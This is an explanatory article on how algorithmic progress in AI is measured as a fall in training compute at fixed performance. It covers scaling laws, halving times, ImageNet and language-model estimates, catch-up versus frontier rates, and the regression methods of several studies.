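# Algorithmic progress as a single number: how it is measured, whether it follows a smooth curve, and what it can forecast

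## What the single number measures

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a system to a fixed level of performance. Developers can improve a model by using more computation to train it or by changing the method, such as with a different network architecture, a better procedure for adjusting the network's weights, or cleaner training text. Researchers usually express the contribution of the method as one annual rate, such as "three times less compute a year", and forecasters use that rate to help project what future systems will be able to do and when.

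Measuring methods by the computation they save is a fairly recent practice in this field. Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by how the computation it needs grows with the length of the list. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explained why that approach is impractical for neural networks, which give approximate answers to problems whose difficulty nobody can measure cleanly. Reported performance scores are also hard to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, and neither gain converts into points on a translation test. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance constant and measured the computation needed to reach it.

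### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable weight in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so the compute C for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

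Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its amount of training data or its training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

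L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the text itself is unpredictable. The term with N is the error from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error from its finite data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list one set of fitted constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the 1-billion-parameter model above has a loss of about 2.58, of which 0.89 is reducible. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.13, which halves the reducible part to 0.44.

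If developers split their compute between parameters and data in the best way, the formula simplifies to a power law in compute alone, L − E = k/C^s, where s is the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues give an exponent of 0.154 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. They measured 0.093 on their own small Transformers (the architecture behind today's large language models), using different data and a different way of cutting text into tokens. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss at 0.154, compared with about 19% at 0.093.

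### The shift to the left

Algorithmic progress can be shown on a graph of model performance against training compute. Compute runs along the bottom on a logarithmic axis, with each gridline marking ten times as much as the one before. Performance runs up the side, measured as either a capability score or inverted loss. Models trained with one method at different compute budgets form a rising line, and models trained with a better method form a second line to the left of it. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, gives rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the position of each token) and filtering the training data as examples of better methods.

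The horizontal gap between the lines shows how much less compute the new method needs to reach the same score, and the vertical gap shows how much higher it scores with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both ways, but the number people cite is nearly always the horizontal one, which is a ratio because the compute axis is logarithmic. Both measures depend on the assumption that compute is a main determinant of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) states this assumption explicitly and adds that a large training run also needs skilled engineers, so a budget alone does not guarantee a powerful model.

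The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe how to calculate it. One model is trained with compute C under the old method, and another with the same C under the new method. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute at which the old method would match the new method's performance. If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common measure for techniques that improve different tests, but they warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help in all domains and many techniques help in only one.

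The same improvement in loss also counts as a larger compute gain when the old method's scaling curve is flatter. Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by 5% at a given compute budget. To match that loss, the old method would need about 1.4 times the compute if its scaling exponent were 0.154, and about 1.7 times if it were 0.093.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline. Hernandez and Brown ask the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over those years, and they estimate that efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. Because the factors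 multiply, forecasters can combine chips, spending and methods in a single quantity. For example, an interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI converts "physical FLOP" into "effective FLOP" and compares the result with an estimate of what a transformative system would require.

Halving time turns a gain into a speed. It is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts the equivalence plainly: if the compute for a fixed result halves every year, effective compute doubles every 12 months. The conversion is

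annual factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

so a halving time of 8 months, which is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, is 2^1.5, or 2.83 times less compute a year. Some authors give the same rate in orders of magnitude, meaning powers of ten.

| Halving time | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Total fall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 2.8× |
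| 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 8× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.45 | 23× |
| 4 months | 8× | 0.90 | 512× |
| 2 months | 64× | 1.81 | about 260,000× |

In an invented example, method A needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 in year 0, method B needs 4 × 10²² a year later, and method C needs 2 × 10²² a year after that. The halving time is 12 months and the annual factor is 2. On a logarithmic axis the three points sit at 22.9, 22.6 and 22.3, on a straight line with a slope of −0.3 a year. On an ordinary axis progress seems to slow, because B saved 4 × 10²² FLOP and C saved only half as much. With method A as the baseline, a developer who runs method C on the original 8 × 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the line by another year predicts that 10²² FLOP will be enough to reach the same loss.

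The line is straight because the two discoveries in the example are evenly spaced. If method C had arrived three years after method B, the same fourfold saving would have taken four years, and the average would have been 1.41× a year.

### What is left after counting compute

Outside controlled experiments, researchers don't observe this rate directly. They infer it by attributing to better methods any improvement in models that larger training budgets don't explain. Economists treat technology in the same way. RAND describes total factor productivity as the "residual" growth left after accounting for increases in hours worked and in the stock of capital. Economists often call it the Solow residual, after Robert Solow.

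*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on how quickly people finish consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. The total effect of progress in the models on time taken was 0.083 on the paper's logarithmic scale, of which greater training compute accounted for 0.048. The remaining 0.035, which the paper calls the Solow residual of AI production, covers architecture, software optimisation and even users' learning.

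*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses algorithmic progress as the difference between two growth rates. The first is the growth in compute that would have produced the improvement in capability by itself, calculated by dividing the growth in capability by the responsiveness of capability to compute. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the actual growth in compute.

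Another example with invented numbers shows how sensitive this residual is to its inputs. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on some capability index, and a tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points when methods are held fixed. Without better methods, compute would have to grow by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year to produce that gain. If it actually grew fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, the residual is 0.9, which is a factor of about 8 a year. If a tenfold rise in compute adds 12 points instead of 10, the same gain requires only 1.25 orders of magnitude. The residual then drops to 0.65, and the annual factor falls by nearly half, to about 4.5. Any growth in compute that nobody counted also shows up in the residual as better methods.

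### Why one number could be enough

A single factor can describe the difference between two methods only if their performance curves are parallel on the logarithmic axis. Write P(C) for the performance that a method reaches with compute C. The assumption is that

P_new(C) = P_old(G × C) for every C

with the same G throughout. In terms of the power law, the two methods share the irreducible loss E and the exponent s, and differ only in the constant k. Then G = (k_old/k_new)^(1/s), and C has dropped out. If the exponents differ, C does not drop out, and the gain changes with the size of the training run.

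If the curves are parallel, researchers can compare algorithms at any level of performance and get the same multiplier. A gain measured in a small experiment also holds in a run a thousand times larger, and an effective-compute figure can use one multiplier without stating the scale at which it was measured. But the assumption that the curves are parallel may well be wrong for the changes that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that it fails for the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts innovations by whether their benefit depends on compute.

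"How much better" can also be defined in two ways, which give the same number when the two methods' curves are parallel. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues ask how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. If the old method uses C and the new one gets the same performance with C/f(C), the gain is f. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often conflate the two definitions even though they might give different values, especially for methods many years apart.

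Suppose the old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and the new one gains 20. At 10²² FLOP, the old method scores 20 and the new one scores 30. To reach 30, the old method needs 10²³ FLOP, ten times more. To reach 20, the new method needs about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, only about 3.2 times less. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but the first calculation divides it by the old method's slope and the second by the new method's. The answers match only if the slopes are equal. If the slopes differ, then to interpret a claim that methods have improved "tenfold", you also need to know which method has to match the other and at what compute budget.

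### Catching up and pushing ahead

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. To measure it, researchers pick a capability score and track each model that reaches it with less training compute than any before. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, fits lines through these record-holders. The resulting rate helps estimate how soon smaller companies, or people with bad intentions, can afford to train what only the leaders can train today.

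Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model had before. Forecasting new capabilities requires this rate, but it is much harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown's main measurement starts from AlexNet, the image classifier that set a record in 2012, and tracks the decline in the compute needed to match it. The figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, because nobody had scaled those methods up to AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the omission was large. They guessed, for example, that matching AlphaGo at Go by simply scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Any frontier figure has to include a similar guess about a training run that never happened, usually made by extrapolating the old method's scaling law, whereas a catch-up figure can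 rest on runs that people actually carried out.

If the curves for two methods were parallel, the horizontal gap between them would be the same above the best existing model's capability as below it, so a rate measured on models that catch up to existing capabilities would also apply at the frontier. Apart from differences in slope, two things can break this link. First, an old method may level off, so that no amount of compute lets it match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain at that level is then undefined. Second, some techniques help only with catching up, such as distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI observes that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to copy the resulting model's capabilities without making the next 10²⁵ FLOP run any more capable.

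Each gain compares two methods at particular budgets, but a forecast needs a series of gains. In the invented example, the series is a straight line by construction, so extending it by a year is trivial. A forecast for real methods depends on whether gains measured at different times, on different tasks and at different scales form one stable curve, and whether that curve continues past the last measurement.

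## Measuring the fall in compute at a fixed level of performance

The simplest way to estimate a rate of algorithmic progress is to draw a line through past models on a graph. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a score on a particular test.
2. List the models that reach it, with the release date and training compute of each.
3. Go through the list in date order and keep a model only if it used less compute than every model before it.
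4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date for the models that remain.
5. Read off the slope. With logarithms to base 10, a slope of −0.5 means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

The third step removes models that used more compute than necessary to reach the level, since a developer who wanted only that level could have used an older recipe that needed less. As a result, only a few models determine the line, even when the list is long.

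### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown were the first to apply this method to neural networks. They tested networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and set the performance level at 79.1% accuracy, which AlexNet reached when they retrained it. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown then trained open-source versions of later classifiers from scratch and measured the compute each one used to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet-b0, the newest of the 16 networks they compared, they got the figures from its developers.

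The compute used to train each network is the number of operations per image, times the 1.28 million images in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, or 69.3 billion operations for each image in the set. EfficientNet-b0 matched its performance after 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion operations. Dividing the first total by the second gives the headline result, a 44-fold fall in compute.

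Six networks held the record at some point. The table splits each one's saving over AlexNet into fewer passes and cheaper passes.

| Network | Year published | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from cheaper passes | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
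| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed less in total to reach AlexNet's accuracy, because it took 8 passes through the training data instead of 90. The other ten networks never held the record for least compute. One of them, VGG-11, is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

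Compute fell 44-fold between the first and last rows. Since 44 is 2^5.46, it halved 5.46 times in seven years, or once every 15.4 months. A line fitted through all six rows, dated only by year, gives 0.75 halvings a year, or a halving time of 16 months, which matches the figure Hernandez and Brown report. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68, each year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (the doubling of what a chip can do for its price every two years) would have cut costs 11-fold. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, compares the result with DNA sequencing, which has a doubling time of 10 months, and solar energy, which has a doubling time of six years.

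Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than dollars because the cost of training depends on much besides algorithms. In less than a year, entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training a network to the higher ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for that accuracy fell only tenfold, over about four years. Cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware contributed to the rest of the fall in cost.

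Even with operations as the unit, small experimental choices changed the result. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes. Had its developers stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) during training. That change often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on its final accuracy. Because the data span seven years, such choices affect the halving time much less than they affect the gain. A gain of 30× would still imply a halving time of 17 months, and dividing the 44× gain by four would lengthen it to about two years.

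They found that the compute needed fell faster on other tasks, measured over shorter periods. The Transformer matched an earlier translation system, seq2seq, with 61 times less compute three years later, a halving time of 6 months. Seq2seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the Transformer reached the same performance about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute after a year. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its own system to the same skill with 5 times less compute after two months, a halving time of 25 days.

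A fivefold gain in two months on Dota would compound to 5⁶, or more than 15,000×, over a full year. OpenAI gives the interval as three months, which lowers the annual figure to 5⁴, or 625×. Hernandez and Brown did not treat such figures as comparable with the ImageNet trend, because a single research group had produced the Go and Dota gains over a short time. Some of the original Dota system's compute also went to retraining it as the game changed.

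### Language models from 2023 to 2025

MIRI applied the method to recent language models in its December 2025 post. Aaron Scher did the analysis, taking training compute from Epoch AI's database of models and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index averages ten widely used benchmarks. Scher set thresholds every five points from 5 to 65 and fitted a separate line to the record-holders at each threshold except 65, which had only one record-holder and so no slope. This left twelve lines.

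Their slopes range from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year. The median is 16× a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also averaged the slopes in orders of magnitude, giving more weight to thresholds with many record-holders and none to thresholds of 50 or higher, which had at most two. The weighted average was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, a halving time of two months.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the 45-point threshold. The six record-holders at that threshold span less than seven months of 2025, starting with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. Their trend line falls by 30,000× a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average would be about 25×.

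The lines for the lower thresholds (5, 10, 15 and 20 points) all start with OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, which scores 21.5 on the index, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. The line for 5 points therefore starts with a model that used far more compute than a score of 5 required, so it probably falls too steeply.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 11 times less and equivalent to a fall of about 47× a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It produced around 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and was more expensive to run. The extra compute used to run it offset some of the compute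 saved in training.

Prices offer a rough check on these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year, which reflects cheaper hardware and market competition as well as better algorithms. Limiting the comparison to open models and dividing out hardware prices leaves about 3× a year. This figure measures the cost of using models rather than training them, and Scher took it as only slight evidence for a lower rate.

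After weighing other published estimates, he judged that catch-up progress over the following year would be about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The headline figure of 60× comes from a single calculation and is well above his best guess.

Critics replied that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which in their view had made up for inefficient methods with sheer compute, so that later models could easily match them with less. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted figure fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic who had pressed the point withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that one or two data points had still moved the average a good deal.

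The objection about reliability is harder to answer. When Scher kept only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, the slopes ranged from 1.15× a year to more than 19,000×. When he included every estimate, the threshold of 50 gave a rate of 2.65 × 10¹⁶. A method whose results vary that much with the choice of data can't support a precise number. Scher replied that he had not claimed one, and that the slopes still suggested a rate well above the 3× a year he had previously believed.

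By the end, the two sides were fairly close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times less. His critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 13 times less, and agreed that 3× a year was too low for catching up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes the same kind of calculation with a different capability score. Its estimates range from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" and includes it in an appendix as a check on a statistical model. Scher objected that the statistical model relied on even fewer AI models at its crucial step.

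A comparison over a longer period gives a lower figure. Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Epoch AI used the rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training to estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to reach the higher score. The result was a gain of 2× to 5× a year. This estimate relies on one pair of models and one exam, and over five years it implies a total gain of between 32× and about 3,000×, a roughly hundredfold range.

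### The choice of threshold

In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed how much the chosen level of performance can matter. They estimated the halving time on ImageNet at five levels of accuracy, counting only the network's first guess.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
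| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The longest halving time is more than eleven times the shortest, but nearly all of that difference comes from the last row. Between the 60% and 84% thresholds, the halving time shortens by less than a third. The best models trained without extra data had reached only about 87%, so the 88% threshold was at the limit of what anyone could achieve.

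Erdil and Besiroglu explain why the edge behaves this way. An early model can reach an easy threshold with moderately more compute, so compute accounts for much of the improvement and the measured saving from better methods is small. For a hard threshold, the early model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute. The measurement then attributes almost all of the improvement to the better method, and the measured rate of progress can be arbitrarily high.

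Hernandez and Brown had also worried that the choice of threshold would affect the result, and were surprised by how little it mattered in their data. They found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at ResNet-50's. Both levels were well below the best accuracy of the time, which may be why the halving times are so similar.

The table's top row also disagrees with Hernandez and Brown's result. It gives a halving time half as long as theirs for nearly the same level of performance, since AlexNet gets about 63% of first guesses right. One difference is that Hernandez and Brown retrained the old networks with modern tools. Their AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original had. This gives the old method some of the benefit of later work, which shrinks the measured gain. Erdil and Besiroglu left re-implementations out of their data partly for this reason.

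The choice of test adds to the uncertainty. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives the example of context length, the amount of text a language model can take in at once. It grew slowly until around 2022 and then very quickly, while error in predicting text fell fairly steadily throughout. A researcher would therefore describe a different history depending on which measure they tracked. To avoid choosing a performance threshold, researchers often fit a statistical model to all performance levels together, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the scaling law.

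### Short intervals and uncertain compute

GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, about a month after xAI's Grok 4. It performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through these two models implies that the compute needed for this performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. This is not a credible estimate of how fast methods were improving.

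OpenAI had chosen where to use its compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, researchers had found around September 2024 how to make good use of much more post-training, the training that follows the main next-token stage. The new techniques let a developer cut the main stage's compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. The discovery was therefore most of a year old when the two models appeared, but on the line it falls in the month between their releases.

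Converting a fall in compute over a short interval into an annual rate magnifies any error in the measurement. If compute falls by a factor g over m months, the annual factor is g^(12/m). If the estimate of one model's training compute is wrong by a factor of two, the annual factor is off by only 10% when the interval is seven years, the period that Hernandez and Brown covered, but by a factor of 3.3 when it is seven months and about 4,000 when it is one month.

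Errors of that size are easy to make. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders infer it from clues about hardware, training time and model size, or leave the model out. Both practices can distort the trend line. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of its training compute. If he had included it, the line at that level could have started lower and fallen more slowly. Leaving out a later model that reached the same level with little compute would instead make the fall look too slow.

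Keeping only record-holders makes the problem worse, because a model whose compute is underestimated sets a false record and stays in the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× a year, largely because of wrong compute figures for two small models. He found the errors by checking the models that most influenced the lines.

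The capability scores are also biased, because developers train their models towards popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. A recent small model can then match an older large one on the test without matching it in ordinary use. The Artificial Analysis index gives considerable weight to tasks that require a model to use software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for those in 2023. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. He admits that he can't quantify the effect.

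### Why a catch-up rate does not carry over to the frontier

All of these figures measure how much less compute is needed to match the performance of earlier models. A forecaster who multiplies the compute of next year's largest training run by 16 or 60 to predict what it will achieve is assuming that the methods that reduce the compute needed for old capabilities will improve new ones by the same factor.

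One reason to doubt this is that the first model to reach a level often uses a great deal of compute to get there. OpenAI says that on some problems, a new capability first takes a lot of compute, and developers then refine it to need much less. Suppose a company in a hurry reaches a new score with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when a careful team using the same methods could have done it with 2 × 10²⁵. A year later, a rival does it with 10²⁵. The catch-up rate is 8×, but only a factor of 2 came from better methods, since the first run used 4 times as much compute as it needed. Something like this seems to have happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3. The two fell in the same capability band, and Claude had apparently used far less compute. One of Scher's critics proposed reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and with the more efficient developers.

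Followers also have advantages that the leader lacked. They can distil the leader's model, they know that the goal is reachable, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it.

On the other hand, catch-up rates could understate progress at the frontier, because they leave out any compute that the first model to reach a level saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown thought this saving might be 100-fold or more. Nobody has measured how far these effects offset each other, so the frontier rate could be above or below the catch-up rate.

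The catch-up rate directly affects how long a capability requires a lot of compute. If a company needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some capability today, others will be able to reach it with 10²⁴ FLOP after about 50 months if the compute needed falls 3× a year, 20 months at 16×, or 14 months at 60×.

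## Estimating the rate with a statistical model

A regression can use every model whose compute, release date and score are known, whereas a trend line through record-holders uses only a handful of models and a single level of performance. The regression fits an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date. Even a model that set no record adds information, because it shows what a given amount of compute achieved in a given year.

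### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which builds on a dataset of 124 ImageNet classifiers. Their equation gives a network's first-guess accuracy as the product of a compute part and a data part:

accuracy = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

v = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

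Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet in 2012 only the constants remain. The predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%. Because the two parts multiply, extra compute can't fully make up for a shortage of data.

The halving time comes from comparing the two coefficients in u. A year of progress adds 0.159, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2. Better methods therefore do the work of a doubling in

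ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years,

or about 8 months. To see how uncertain this was, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their data, a procedure known as bootstrapping. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. In annual factors, the interval runs from about 1.4× to 10×. It easily includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found.

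Very different sets of coefficients matched the data almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the resamples, depending on the form of the equation, the fit switched to a different set. Erdil and Besiroglu stabilized the estimates with priors, starting assumptions that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

They also asked how much of the improvement between two networks came from better methods. The answer depends on the order of the changes. If a 2012 network is given 2016 methods and then more compute, the gain attributed to methods differs from the gain if compute is added first. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, methods accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and compute for 35%. Across eleven pairs of networks, the share for methods ranged from 25% to 71%, and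 it was lower for pairs that started from later networks.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by adding time to the scaling law introduced earlier, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data count for more. A model with N parameters and D tokens then performs like an older model with more of both. If t is the number of years since a reference date, the effective quantities are

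N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t),

where g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t),

with α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. The regression estimates α, β, α_year and β_year, and dividing recovers the growth rates: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and

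halving time = ln 2/(g_N + g_D).

Ho and colleagues estimate α at 0.068 and α_year at 0.004, so parameter efficiency grows at 0.06 a year. They estimate β at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036, so data efficiency grows at 0.90 a year. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. They report the median over bootstrap resamples, which is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is equivalent to a 2.7× gain each year, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. The "three times a year" that forecasters often use comes from this estimate.

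The regression can't reliably separate progress in using data from progress in using parameters. On these coefficients, nearly all the progress came from getting more out of the data, but the intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero. Resamples that give a high value for one give a low value for the other, so their combined effect is much better determined than either alone. Anson Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters.

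The data came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models that the team tested themselves. They collected more than 400 models and had the necessary details for about 231, published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a score on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, both made of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The scores were perplexities, or e^L where L is the loss, so a model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from any paper, because one paper had supplied 14.

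To choose an equation, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications. These varied in whether each test had its own constants, exponents or rate of progress, and in how strongly the fit penalised large coefficients. The team left out one model at a time, fitted each equation to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing model's score. The equation they preferred has separate constants A and B for each test but shares the exponents and the rate of progress. It also sets E, the irreducible loss, to zero, because they could not estimate it precisely from the data. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. One other equation predicted very slightly better but had two more parameters. Equations in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time did almost as well, so the data hardly distinguish between these accounts of progress.

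Ho and colleagues then changed their assumptions one at a time.

| Version of the analysis | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best equations combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Best split of compute between parameters and data | 8.6 | 4.5 to 14.5 |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
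| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Repeated passes through the data counted, incomplete records dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Repeated passes counted, one pass assumed where unknown | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Transformers left out | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

Most of the central estimates lie within a month of each other. This agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, since they all come from much the same models and rest on the assumption of steady exponential progress. The intervals are a better guide to what the data can support. The interval for the ten best equations combined runs from 1.6× to 256× a year. Without the Transformers, the interval includes negative halving times, which would mean that methods were getting worse.

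Changes in how researchers test models add to the noise. A year of progress in this dataset lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, switching an LSTM from whole words to pieces of words lowered perplexity by about 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data lowered a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Each change lowered perplexity more than three years of average progress would. Ho and colleagues expect such effects to act mostly as noise but acknowledge that the switch to word pieces may have exaggerated progress from around the time of the first GPT.

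### Compute against methods

Ho and colleagues also converted their rate into a total. They write that between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved performance about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But a halving time of 8.4 months implies a factor of only about 7,400 over nine years (108 months is 12.86 halvings, and 2^12.86 is about 7,400).

Their chart of the total uses the combined estimate from the ten best equations, but a halving time of 7.8 months still gives only about 15,000× over nine years. Counting 2014 to 2023 as ten full years comes closest, giving about 20,000× at a halving time of 8.4 months. Their figures for physical compute also fit a ten-year count. They say that it doubled every six months and grew about a million-fold, but at that rate it would have grown only about 260,000-fold in nine years.

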